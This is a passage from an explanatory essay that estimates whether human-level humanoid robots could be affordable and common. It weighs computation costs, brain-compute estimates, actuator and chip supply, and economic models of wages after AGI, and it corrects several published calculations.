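# Computing and Manufacturing Limits on Affordable Human-Level Humanoid Robots

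## What makes a capable robot expensive or rare

A humanoid robot has roughly the size and shape of a person, which lets it work in buildings and with tools designed for people. Companies in China, the United States and Europe already sell small numbers of humanoids, mostly for research, demonstrations and trials in factories and warehouses. These machines cannot yet do most of the manual jobs that people do. Even if better software closes that gap, a robot able to do a job might cost more per hour than the worker it replaces, or there might be too few robots for most employers to get one. Much writing about the future of AI overlooks these limits and assumes that, once the software is good enough, machines will take over physical work along with office work.

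### AGI can exist without being affordable or common

Authors define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in many ways. Here it means AI that can do nearly all the work a person can do, whatever it costs to run. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models AGI as a way to turn computation into work. Each kind of work in his model requires a certain amount of computation to replace one unit of human work, and AGI exists once that amount is finite for every kind. The amount can still be so large that it makes more sense to leave the job to a person and use the computers for something else.

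Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, set a much higher bar. They wrote for a forecasting contest whose organisers had in mind AI that does nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less", and they call such AI transformative AGI once people have deployed it at scale. They set the cost limit at $25 per hour, which has to cover running the AI, a robot body where the job needs one, and a share of the cost of developing the model. This limit is deliberately generous, since it is more than roughly nine in ten of the world's earners make. Their examples of capable machines that would still fail include an AI as intelligent as a person that advises governments and writes best-selling books but needs outsized computers to run, and a robot that can do most human labour but costs too much to replace low-wage workers.

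Apart from cost, the number of robots is also a limit. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count about 5 billion working people, who put in some 10 trillion hours a year. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If every one of those robots matched a human worker and ran day and night all year, together they would supply about 140 million hours, or one hour for every 70,000 that people work. A participant in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published by Asterisk, expected 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots. He compared this to Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, which has working technology but still needs years to build up its fleet.

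### Training, inference and how to count computation

Today's leading AI models are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training is the computation that adjusts these numbers, using huge amounts of data or practice, until the model performs well. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model each time someone uses it. A chatbot performs inference when a user sends it a question, while a working robot performs it continuously because it has to keep turning new camera images into movements.

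Engineers measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A training run takes a total amount of computation, in FLOP, and a developer short of chips can let it run for longer. A robot catching a falling cup must finish computing before the cup lands, so inference on a robot depends on the rate of computation, in FLOP/s.

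The computing rate a model needs can be converted into an hourly cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, delivers about 10^15 (a million billion) useful FLOP/s. They assumed that a very large customer could rent one for $2.50 an hour, though the lowest public price they found that May was $4.76. At the assumed price, a model that needs 10^15 FLOP/s to keep pace with a person costs $2.50 an hour to run, while one that needs 10^18 FLOP/s requires a thousand chips and costs $2,500 an hour. Chips have improved since then, but the cost still rises in proportion to the FLOP/s required, and nobody has measured how many FLOP/s human-level work requires.

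The training cost per hour of work falls as a model does more work, because a developer pays for a training run once and can then copy the model freely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider a future in which AGI has become about 100,000 times cheaper than their 2023 estimate, and the top of their range for training in that future is $700 billion. At that price, training adds $10 to each hour of work if the model does 70 billion hours, and 70 cents if it does a trillion hours, a tenth of what humanity works in a year. The inference cost per hour doesn't fall in this way, since the trillionth hour takes as much computation as the first. More than one training run may be needed, however, because a model for pharmacists may be of little use to plumbers. When they added up the world's need for chips, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for the equivalent of one complete training run per billion hours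 of labour.

### The parts of a humanoid

Joints account for most of a humanoid's cost. Each joint is moved by an actuator, which usually combines a motor, gears, a position sensor and electronics in one housing. Electric motors spin fast but produce little turning force, so most actuators contain a reducer, a precision gearbox that trades speed for turning force and lets a small motor lift a heavy leg. Denain and Rivière put the number of reducers at 20 to 40 per humanoid, depending on the design.

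Hands pack many small joints into little space. A human hand can move in 20 to 27 independent ways, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, and most robot hands manage far fewer because several of their joints move together. Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for manufacturing research, built a cost model of cheap, mid-range and high-end humanoids and identified flexible hands as the biggest bottleneck. The other parts are more familiar. They include a frame, a battery, sensors (cameras, balance sensors, and force and touch sensors) and an on-board computer that coordinates the joints, often correcting their movement a thousand or more times per second. Heavier computation can run in a data centre, and the owner then pays for it by the hour instead of buying it with the robot.

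The bill of materials is the total cost of the parts in one robot, before assembly, development and profit. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* (April 2026) attributes 40 to 60 percent of this cost to actuators, 10 to 20 percent to sensors, 10 to 15 percent to computing and control, and 5 to 10 percent each to the frame and the battery. Such breakdowns have no fixed line for hands, because analysts usually count the motors in hands as actuators and the touch pads as sensors.

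### What an hour of robot work costs

An employer comparing a robot with a worker needs the cost per human-equivalent hour, meaning what it costs a machine to do the work that a person does in one hour:

**cost per human-equivalent hour = (purchase price ÷ hours of service + maintenance + electricity + computation) ÷ speed relative to a person**

Maintenance, electricity and computation are costs per hour of running. Hours of service are the hours the robot works before its owner scraps it. Speed must be the rate at which the robot finishes work relative to a person's, so a robot that moves as fast as a person but has to repeat half its attempts has a speed of one half. Epoch AI records both success rate and speed for each task in its assessments of what robots can do.

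The figures in this example are invented. A robot costs $40,000 and works for 20,000 hours, so the body costs $2.00 an hour. Maintenance adds $0.90 an hour, electricity $0.10 and computation $1.00, for a total of $4.00. The robot works half as fast as a person, so it costs $8.00 to do what a person does in an hour. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Case | Body | Maintenance and electricity | Computation | Per hour of running | Per human-equivalent hour |
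|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 | $8.00 |
| Computation costs 100 times more | $2.00 | $1.00 | $100.00 | $103.00 | $206.00 |
| Robot lasts one tenth as long | $20.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $22.00 | $44.00 |

Either change takes the robot from well under $25 an hour to well over it. The remedies have nothing in common, though. With computation at $100 an hour, a manufacturer who gave the body away would bring the cost down only from $206 to $202. With a robot that wears out after 2,000 hours, free computation would save $2 out of $44. Whichever term is largest decides the matter, and progress on the others hardly shows. (The short-lived case is also a little kind to the robot, since a machine that wears out ten times sooner would probably need more repairs too.)

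In 2025, Todd did a similar calculation with figures meant to be realistic in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, an essay republished by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He assumed a future robot price of $10,000 and three years of round-the-clock service, about 26,000 hours, so the hardware costs $0.40 an hour. Maintenance adds about another $0.40 an hour and electricity $0.03. Computation initially costs about $10 an hour, more than nine tenths of the total, but Todd expected this cost to fall to almost nothing within six years.

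Todd's $10 figure is a rough stand-in based on the price of a language model's output. He assumed that a person takes in or produces about 300 tokens (fragments of words) a minute, multiplied that by ten to allow for video and checking, and applied the price of OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. A robot's controller may need much more or much less computation.

Todd's estimate also assumes how many hours the robot works. McKinsey's analysts report that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while work shifts last eight to twelve. Fraunhofer IPA finds that actuators, gears, batteries and sensors only partly meet industrial requirements for service life. If Todd's robot worked 2,000 hours a year, about as many as a full-time worker, its hardware would cost $1.67 an hour instead of $0.40. His calculation also leaves out speed, so it implicitly assumes that the robot keeps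 up with a person.

### Why cheap robots can still be rare

The purchase price in the formula is what the buyer pays, which can be far above what the robot cost to make. Once a developer has trained a capable model, copies of it can run on every suitable computer almost at once, but robot bodies take longer to produce. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. The factory's parts suppliers also have to expand, and at present they have little reason to. McKinsey's analysts say that demand is too low to justify dedicated production lines for humanoid parts, while the high cost of parts made in small batches keeps demand low.

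The chip shortage that began in 2020 shows how long such a delay can last even when everyone wants to end it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recount that carmakers cancelled chip orders when the pandemic cut their sales, and demand then recovered faster than anyone had planned for. The shortage reduced car production by about 11 million vehicles in 2021 alone and cost the industry an estimated $210 billion in revenue. Car chips made up only about a tenth of the chip market and did not need the most advanced factories, yet chipmakers took at least three years to meet the demand.

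When a useful product is scarce, buyers bid its price up towards what it is worth to them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, gives figures that show how far a robot's price could rise. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot as capable as a person could work three times as many hours, and with expert AI direction it might do twice as much per hour. That would be about $240,000 of work a year from a machine that costs roughly $100,000 to produce. A buyer who paid $100,000 would recover it in five months, so a seller with few robots and many customers could charge more.

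In the invented example above, a tenfold rise in price, from $40,000 to $400,000, raises the cost from $8 to $44 an hour, exactly as a tenfold cut in working life does. Whether the high price comes from costly parts or a shortage of robots makes no difference to the employer's bill, but it matters a lot for forecasting the next decade. If the cause is a shortage, the high price gives manufacturers a reason to build more factories, and it should fall as they open. If the parts or the computation are inherently costly, more factories will lower the price only to the extent that larger-scale production reduces those costs.

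### Four views of what happens after AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that human-level AI will very probably need so much computation that it remains more expensive than people until at least 2043. Moravec's paradox is that movement and perception are easy for people but hard for machines, while calculation is the reverse. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, uses it to argue that physical work needs so much more computation than office work that people may keep doing it long after machines have taken over the rest. A third view, based on supply studies such as McKinsey's, is that the robot's body will be the scarce part, because few firms can make its gears, screws and force sensors in quantity. Todd and Forethought expect cheap robots within years of human-level AI, because mass production will lower hardware costs and AI will speed up factory construction.

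## The view that computation will keep human-level AI more expensive than people

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4 percent. Both work in AI and think machines as intelligent as people may well exist by then, but their biggest doubt is what such machines would cost to run. Sanders wrote his doctorate on possible successors to the silicon transistor, a subject closely related to this part of the argument.

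They list ten conditions and estimate the chance that each will hold by 2043, assuming that the earlier ones do.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| AGI can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% |
| Inference costs less than $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% |
| Manufacturers make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
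| Regulation does not cause a decisive delay | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause or advise a decisive delay | 90% |
| War does not cause a decisive delay | 70% |
| Pandemics do not cause a decisive delay | 90% |
| Economic depression does not cause a decisive delay | 95% |
| **All ten together** | **0.4%** |

Even if the software were certain to succeed and no war, slump or hostile law intervened, the three hardware conditions (inference, robots, and chips and power) would leave a probability of 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46, or 4.4 percent. The claim is about the next two decades. With a deadline of 2100, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get 41 percent, and the probability of the inference condition rises from 16 to 75 percent, more than that of any other condition.

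The software estimates are based on how slowly AI had mastered tasks that looked easy. By 2023, a project to simulate a roundworm had run for about a decade without getting the simulated worm to crawl or eat, although biologists had mapped all 302 of the animal's neurons. Learning is a separate condition because some skills need real-world practice, one attempt at a time. An AI chef that has to taste each soufflé before improving the next learns no faster than a human chef. If AGI arrives in the late 2030s, it might not finish learning these skills by 2043.

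### Estimating the brain's computation

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They start there because there is no AGI to measure and the brain is the only system known to do human work.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reach this figure by correcting a lower one from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI forecasting. Cotra took the brain to have about 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Each passes on a signal about once a second. Counting one arithmetic operation per signal gave her 10^15 FLOP/s, and in several calculations she used 10^16 to be safe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders object that a neuron also computes when it does not fire. Since a neuron can fire about 100 times a second, they multiply by 100.

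Proponents of this view multiply their estimate by roughly another 1,000 because real neurons are complicated. Their main evidence is a 2021 study in which Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the signals of one pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the human brain. The network needed about 1,000 artificial neurons and hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers.

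Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used four methods, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders summarise it: counting neurons and the work each might do, comparing brain regions with programs that do similar jobs, working from the brain's energy use, and estimating how much information its parts exchange. The results ran from about 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own estimate is near the top of his range, about 100,000 times higher than that figure.

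The next table converts three estimates into costs on the H100, at the assumed bulk price of $2.50 an hour and the public price of $4.76. The last column shows the cost at the lower price after the 38-fold gain that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders project from 15 more years of chip progress.

| Computation needed | H100 chips | Hourly cost at $2.50 a chip | Hourly cost at $4.76 a chip | Hourly cost after a 38-fold gain |
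|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 | $2.50 | $4.76 | $0.07 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | $250 | $476 | $6.60 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | $250,000 | $476,000 | $6,600 |

If the 10^15 estimate is right, computation was already cheap enough in 2023 and only the software was missing. If the figure is 10^17, AGI is ten times too expensive on 2023 chips but affordable on chips from the late 2030s. At 10^20, it remains far too expensive throughout the period.

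### Is the brain estimate too high?

The factor of 1,000 is the weakest part of the estimate. Beniaguev's network shows how much arithmetic it takes to imitate a neuron, which may be far more than the neuron contributes to a task. Imitation is inefficient in the other direction too, since it would probably take many synapses to reproduce one artificial neuron. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves point out that a brain uses billions of neurons for arithmetic that a few thousand transistors can do.

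Vision offers a partial test. If the brain performs 10^20 FLOP/s, its visual areas account for a good share of that. A machine that sees as well as a person should then need millions of times more computation than any vision program has used. Yet programs already match people on many tests of perception. This suggests that a machine can do some of the brain's work with far less computation, though it doesn't settle what the brain computes.

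Energy is also a problem. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, a minimum called the Landauer limit. If each operation erases 16 bits, the length of a number in common AI arithmetic, then 10^20 FLOP/s takes at least 5 watts and 10^21 takes nearly 50, while the whole brain runs on about 20. The authors replied to critics that an operation need not erase 16 bits and that they don't believe the brain works at the limit. They are right about the physics, because the limit applies only to erased information. But the brain could then reach 10^21 FLOP/s only by avoiding most of this erasure, and nobody has shown that it does.

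### How the 16 percent comes out

A lower estimate of the brain's computation doesn't directly refute the 16 percent, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't assume that AGI needs the same amount of computation as the brain. They consider ten cases, each with a 10 percent chance. Eight of them together span four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) on either side of the brain's level, and the other two cover anything lower or higher.

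They see reasons why an AGI might need either less computation than a human brain or more. An AGI answering phones doesn't need a sense of smell or athletic reflexes, whereas a human call-centre worker keeps the whole brain running. But evolution had a very long time to make brains efficient, and first versions of a technology tend to be crude.

For hardware, they give a 2 percent chance of no improvement in computation per dollar, 50 percent for a tenfold gain, 40 percent for a hundredfold gain, 6 percent for a thousandfold gain and 2 percent for ten-thousandfold or more. Combining the two sets of probabilities reproduces their result.

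| Computation AGI needs | Chance of this need | Hardware gain that brings the cost below $25 | Chance of that gain | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP/s or less | 10% | 10 times | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10% | 100 times | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 10% | 1,000 times | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10% | 10,000 times | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10^20 FLOP/s or more | 60% | More than 10,000 times | About 0% | 0% |
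| **Total** | | | | **15.6%** |

(A combination that lands on exactly $25 counts as a failure here. That seems fair, since the $25 also has to pay for the robot and the training.)

Nearly two thirds of the total comes from the first row, where AGI needs so little computation that an ordinary improvement in chips is enough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this, and are 99 percent sure that if human-cost AGI exists by 2043, it will be because it needs far less computation than a brain.

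The result depends heavily on where the ten cases are centred. Moving them all down by one order of magnitude adds about 10 percentage points. Centring them on Cotra's 10^15 to 10^16, with the hardware forecast unchanged, raises the inference condition from 16 to about 65 percent. The combined probability of the three hardware conditions then rises from 4.4 to 18 percent.

The upper end of the spread is also hard to defend. In four of the ten cases, AGI needs more than ten times the brain's computation. The argument that first versions are crude supports this for the first AGI, but the condition concerns the cheapest AGI available by 2043. These are the same only if AGI arrives just before the deadline. The authors expect roughly that, but a reader who expects AGI earlier should put less weight on those four cases.

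### Why chips are unlikely to close the gap

At 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, the 2023 cost is between 10,000 and 100,000 times the $25 limit. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect better hardware to cut that cost by a factor of 10 to 100. They start from Nvidia's move from the A100 chip to the H100, which took about three years and improved computation per dollar by about 2.1 times. Fifteen years at that pace gives a 38-fold gain, and they reserve the remaining five years before 2043 for manufacturing.

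They doubt that even this pace will last. The H100 performs about 3.2 times as many operations per second as the A100 because its transistors are about 50 percent denser, its clock runs about 40 percent faster, and each transistor does about 50 percent more useful arithmetic per clock cycle. Density gains are slowing. TSMC, which makes the leading AI chips, raised transistor density by 74 to 88 percent in earlier generations but forecast gains of about 30 percent and then a little over 10 percent for the two generations due by 2025.

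Heat limits clock speeds. A transistor is a switch that a small voltage on its gate turns on and off. At room temperature, the gate voltage has to change by at least 60 millivolts to change the current tenfold, whatever the transistor's material or shape, so cutting the current 10,000-fold takes at least 240 millivolts. The energy used per switching grows with the square of the voltage, so this minimum voltage means engineers cannot keep lowering that energy by shrinking the transistor. This is a large part of why clock speeds have stayed between about 1 and 5 billion ticks per second since the mid-2000s.

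An H100 with its cooling and supporting electronics draws about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about 10 cents an hour. A machine that needs 10^20 FLOP/s would need about 100,000 H100s, so even if the chips were free, it would use about $10,000 of electricity an hour. At 10^21 FLOP/s, each machine would need about a gigawatt, and 100 million of them would use roughly as much power as the Earth receives from the sun.

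Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider several ways round the 60-millivolt limit. Running chips near absolute zero would work, but it would be extremely expensive and there isn't enough helium. More precise manufacturing would allow a smaller difference between on and off, though not by many orders of magnitude. A different kind of switch could beat the limit, and the tunnel transistor, Sanders's favourite candidate, can already do so in principle. They give a 20 percent chance that someone invents a better, mass-producible device by about 2035, a 5 percent chance that it is more than ten times better, and a 30 percent chance that industry can then scale it up in time, for a combined chance of 0.3 percent. Past experience is discouraging, since the six major transistor improvements they looked up took 12 to 40 years to go from prototype to mass production.

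Chip design is the most promising way left to make computation cheaper. An H100 uses about 80,000 transistors for each operation it performs per clock cycle, which looks like a lot. If designers keep getting 50 percent more computation from each transistor every three years, the gain over 15 years will be about sevenfold.

This case against a ten-thousandfold hardware gain is strong. The best reply is that the physics limits the energy of each switching event, but doesn't determine how many switching events an operation takes and doesn't affect how many operations a job takes. The number of operations depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a program needs to reach a given level of performance. Physical limits can therefore keep AGI expensive only if the software also needs a great deal of computation, and the evidence for that is the disputed brain estimate.

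### Robots, wafers and power plants

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the robot condition a 60 percent probability. They guess that a body would last about 20,000 hours, based on the lifetimes of long-haul trucks (12,000 hours), tractors (4,000 to 10,000) and computer-controlled milling machines (30,000). If $10 of the $25 hourly limit goes to the body, it can cost $200,000. They thought a humanoid like Boston Dynamics' Atlas might sell for about that, judging from the $75,000 price of Spot, the company's smaller four-legged robot. Tesla was discussing a price of $20,000 for its own humanoid. Price was therefore not an obvious barrier.

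They worried more about the number of robots needed. If AGI took over a tenth of the world's work and four fifths of that work needed a body, factories would have to make 40 million robots a year. Production would have to double about every 18 months until 2042 to reach that rate from the 16,000 humanoids that Denain and Rivière estimate for 2025.

Chip production is measured in wafers, silicon discs that each hold about 50 H100-sized chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that future chips will be 100 times as fast as the H100 and that an AGI will need 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s. On those assumptions, running enough machines to do a tenth of the world's work would take 300,000 to 30 million wafers, and training them would take 20,000 to a billion. In 2022 the world made about 2 million wafers of the most advanced chips, and Nvidia used perhaps 20,000 wafers a year.

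They give equal weight to seven cases, which require from fewer than 100,000 wafers to more than a billion, and a corresponding amount of power. They estimate the chance of meeting both requirements at 98 percent in the two smallest cases, 86 percent at a million wafers, 34 percent at 10 million, 3 percent at 100 million and below 1 percent in the two largest. The average is 46 percent. At 100 million wafers, the machines would need about 1,000 gigawatts of generation, roughly twice what the United States produces.

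### Objections to multiplying the steps

A long enough list of conditions can make almost anything look impossible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves mention a well-known case from 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each a 50 percent chance, and arrived at 2 percent overall. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than first thought, so the chance of surviving the sixth should be higher than 50 percent.

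They respond that they estimated each probability assuming the earlier conditions hold, and that their forecast for chip production would otherwise be far lower than 46 percent. They also allow some trade-offs, since cheap inference can come from better chips, more efficient software or both. The same method gives 41 percent for 2100, so it doesn't always produce a tiny number.

However, their own figures show that they don't apply the defence consistently. A trillion hours of machine work at $25 an hour brings in $25 trillion a year. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that pays for about 1.1 billion chips running all year, or about 23 million wafers. Three of the seven wafer cases require 100 million wafers or more, so the machines in those cases would cost more than $25 an hour. (More wafers would be affordable if chips became cheaper instead of faster, but the wafer estimates assume faster chips.)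 Without those three cases, the chip condition averages 79 percent. The overall result rises only from 0.4 to 0.7 percent, so it would be small even without this inconsistency.

Critics raised a related complaint about the last five conditions. A war or a pandemic delays AGI rather than making it impossible, and a project that is ahead of schedule can absorb the delay. The authors replied that they had counted only events bad enough to push AGI past 2043, and that any project that succeeds will probably do so with little time to spare. Their reply is reasonable if the first five conditions are as unlikely as they think. If AGI is easier to build than they think, it will come earlier, and most of these interruptions will matter less.

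The list also has five items that could slow AI down and none that could speed it up. One critic added three lucky breaks, each with a 5 percent chance of putting a late project back on schedule, and got about a 14 percent chance that at least one would do so. But this assumes that a single break makes up the whole shortfall, which is optimistic when the shortfall might be a factor of 10,000.

The learning condition drew sharper criticism. People pick up most new physical skills in tens of hours, and a developer can run thousands of copies of a program at once and pool what they learn. Even a modest gain from pooling would fit years of practice into months. The reply was that copies help only where feedback is easy to get. A chess program can play millions of games in a day, but a self-driving car has to drive in real traffic, and after years of work on large fleets such cars were still learning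 more slowly than teenagers. Some skills, such as running a company, also depend on relationships that take years to build. Transformative AGI has to do nearly all valuable work, so a few slow skills do matter. Still, 40 percent looks low, because the condition already assumes algorithms that can learn as people do.

### What has happened since 2023

Driving was one of the paper's main examples of AI falling short. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that Waymo had worked on it for 14 years without reaching human-level performance, and that it wasn't obvious that AI drivers would match people in quality and cost by 2043. By the time of the Asterisk debate, Waymo had working technology. This weakens their pessimism about algorithms, but Waymo's fleet has grown slowly, as you would expect from their argument about physical deployment.

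The paper's expectations for chip demand were too low. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had been growing by about 50 percent a year, to around $16 billion, and the paper called it aggressive to assume that this pace would continue, which would have brought revenue to about $65 billion a year by mid-2026. Fortune (2026), in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, reported data-centre revenue of $89 billion in one quarter, an annual rate of more than $350 billion. Revenue overstates the growth in computing capacity if prices rise, but these figures show that buyers will increase their spending on AI chips much faster than the paper allowed for.

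The most important premise is how much computation AGI needs, and it has been tested only indirectly. Todd used the price of a leading language model to get a stand-in figure of $10 an hour for a robot's computation. At the $2.50 chip price, $10 buys 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 25,000 times less than the lower brain estimate. Models at such prices already do a good deal of office work, and nobody could sell that work at those prices if it needed anything like 10^20 FLOP/s. But the models still lack many human abilities, and those might take far more computation than the ones they have.

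## The view that physical work needs far more computation than office work

Language models already do some office work cheaply, so machine labour will stay expensive only if the abilities they lack are expensive to provide. Bara expects this to be true of physical work, and he bases this on Moravec's paradox.

### Why movement is hard for machines

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as people until the 2010s.

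The usual explanation is that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine how animals see and move, while abstract reasoning is new. Erdil thinks age alone can't be the reason, because basic communication is also old and computers are far better at it than people. He thinks a skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, as perception and movement did. These skills look easy to us because almost everyone has them to a similar degree.

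Erdil adds that evolution could have refined only the brain's general design and the way it learns, which in a computer would be the algorithms. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, too little to specify the brain's 100 trillion or so connections one by one, which would take about 100,000 gigabytes. On this account, physical skills are hard for machines because nobody has found algorithms as good as the brain's. Such skills could take a long time to program and still need little computation to run, whereas Bara's argument depends on them needing a lot.

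The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the paradox empirically and that it mainly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. The slow progress of robots fits the paradox, but a few famous examples are weak evidence for a general law.

### Wages when computation can replace a worker

Restrepo begins with an equation for how much of each kind of work gets done:

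**X = L + Q ÷ α**

X is the amount of work done, L the hours of human labour, Q the computation used on the task, and α the computation needed to replace one hour of labour. If α is 10^18 FLOP, 10^18 operations add as much as an hour of human labour. If α is infinite, no computer can do the task. The total computation used on all tasks can't exceed the capacity of the world's computers.

In this model, once AGI exists and computing capacity keeps growing, wages converge to α times the price of computation, where α is the amount of computation needed to replace a worker. If replacing a worker takes a hundred H100s at $2.50 per chip-hour, that worker would earn $250 an hour. Wages are therefore higher when computation is more expensive, and people move to whichever of their possible jobs would take the most computation to replace.

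Wages then stop rising with the economy. Computing capacity keeps growing while the number of workers doesn't, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo expects machines to take over all "bottleneck" work, which is work essential for growth, such as producing food and energy. People may keep some other work, such as hospitality or crafts, but their pay still can't exceed the cost of the computing needed to replace them.

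Restrepo's model has no separate price for robot bodies. He assumes that computers can control machines wherever a job needs them, and for physical work he treats Q as a bundle of computation and energy. If bodies are expensive, manual wages could stay above his limit.

He also considers two paths to this future. If the software exists but computation is scarce, machines take over the least demanding tasks first and wages adjust gradually. If computation is plentiful but the software is missing, machines take over a task suddenly once somebody works out how to program it. In Bara's extension, computing capacity holds back the automation of manual work, as on the gradual path. Erdil's explanation of Moravec's paradox fits the sudden path better.

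### A higher computing cost for physical tasks

Bara presents his note as dropping an assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate. But α already differs between tasks in Restrepo's model. What the note really adds is the possibility that α is infinite for some essential physical tasks, or that the world's computing capacity stops growing. It gives this condition for people to keep at least part of a task:

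**α × L > Q_max**

Q_max is the most computation the world will ever perform in a year. If α is 10^21 FLOP and the task takes a billion hours of labour a year, people keep some of it unless capacity passes 10^30 FLOP a year. (The formal statement defines L as the labour that people still put into the task in the distant future, which assumes the conclusion. The condition makes better sense if L is the labour that machines would have to replace.)

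If α is infinite, workers in essential physical jobs keep a fixed share of income forever. In Bara's example, that share is one half because physical and office work contribute equally to production. Bara accepts that if α is very large but finite, growing capacity eventually catches up and the share falls to zero, as in Restrepo's original model.

He suggests that energy limits or the need to react in real time might make α infinite. That is hard to believe, because people do these jobs in real time with brains that run on about 20 watts. The argument therefore depends on how large α is.

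### Checking the 92-year wait

Bara's numerical example sets α at 10^14 FLOP per hour of office work and 10^21 per hour of physical work. Labour is 10^9 hours a year. World computing capacity starts at 10^22 FLOP a year and grows by about 22 percent annually, and a task counts as automated once capacity exceeds α × L. The waiting time in years is then

**t = ln(α × L ÷ starting capacity) ÷ 0.2**

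Office work needs 10^23 FLOP a year, which is ten times the starting capacity and takes 11.5 years to reach. Physical work needs 10^30 FLOP a year, which is 100 million times the starting capacity and takes 92 years to reach.

The note puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at 10^22 FLOP per second but then mistakenly uses the same number as FLOP per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the correct starting figure is about 3 × 10^29 FLOP per year. With that figure, office work becomes automatable immediately, and physical work follows after about 6 years instead of 92.

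A second problem works in the other direction, because a billion hours is the work of only about 500,000 full-time employees. Doing the work of a billion manual workers, at 2,000 hours each per year, would take 2 × 10^33 FLOP a year. At 22 percent growth, the wait is 44 years.

That growth rate is probably too low. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^18 FLOP/s for the world's computers in 2007 and 10^21 for current capacity, the second based on a count of AI-type chips in early 2023. This implies growth of about 54 percent a year. Bara's figure for 2025 is ten times higher still, which would mean that capacity has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2023. These growth rates are rough because the estimates count different things, but Nvidia's data-centre revenue has grown at a similar pace since 2023.

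Only the first row of this table comes from Bara. The others are recalculations that keep his 10^21 FLOP per hour of physical work.

| Case | Labour, hours a year | Starting capacity, FLOP a year | Growth a year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10^9 | 10^22 | 22% | 92 years |
| Units corrected | 10^9 | 3 × 10^29 | 22% | 6 years |
| A billion manual workers | 2 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^29 | 22% | 44 years |
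| The same, growth from 2007 to 2023 | 2 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^29 | 54% | 20 years |
| The same, growth since 2023 | 2 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^29 | 150% | 10 years |

Every row assumes that all the world's AI computers do manual work, which makes the waits too short. The last row also assumes that capacity keeps growing until it is more than 6,000 times that of 2025. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, doubt that computing capacity will keep growing as it has. They show that yearly gains in ordinary processors' performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. Graphics chips kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

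But the table leaves out better software. Thompson and colleagues report that from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training computation would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. Nobody has shown that the computation needed to run robots will fall as quickly, but even a hundredfold drop would shorten the 44-year wait to 21 years.

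If one hour of manual work takes 10^21 operations, an H100 running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 278 hours to replace it, which would cost about $700 at $2.50 an hour. That is 28 times the $25 limit set by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. But they expect hardware to improve 38-fold over 15 years, which would reduce the cost to about $18 and leave $7 of the limit for the robot. Even if Bara's α is right, the price of computation might protect manual jobs only until the late 2030s.

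### Where the figure for physical work comes from

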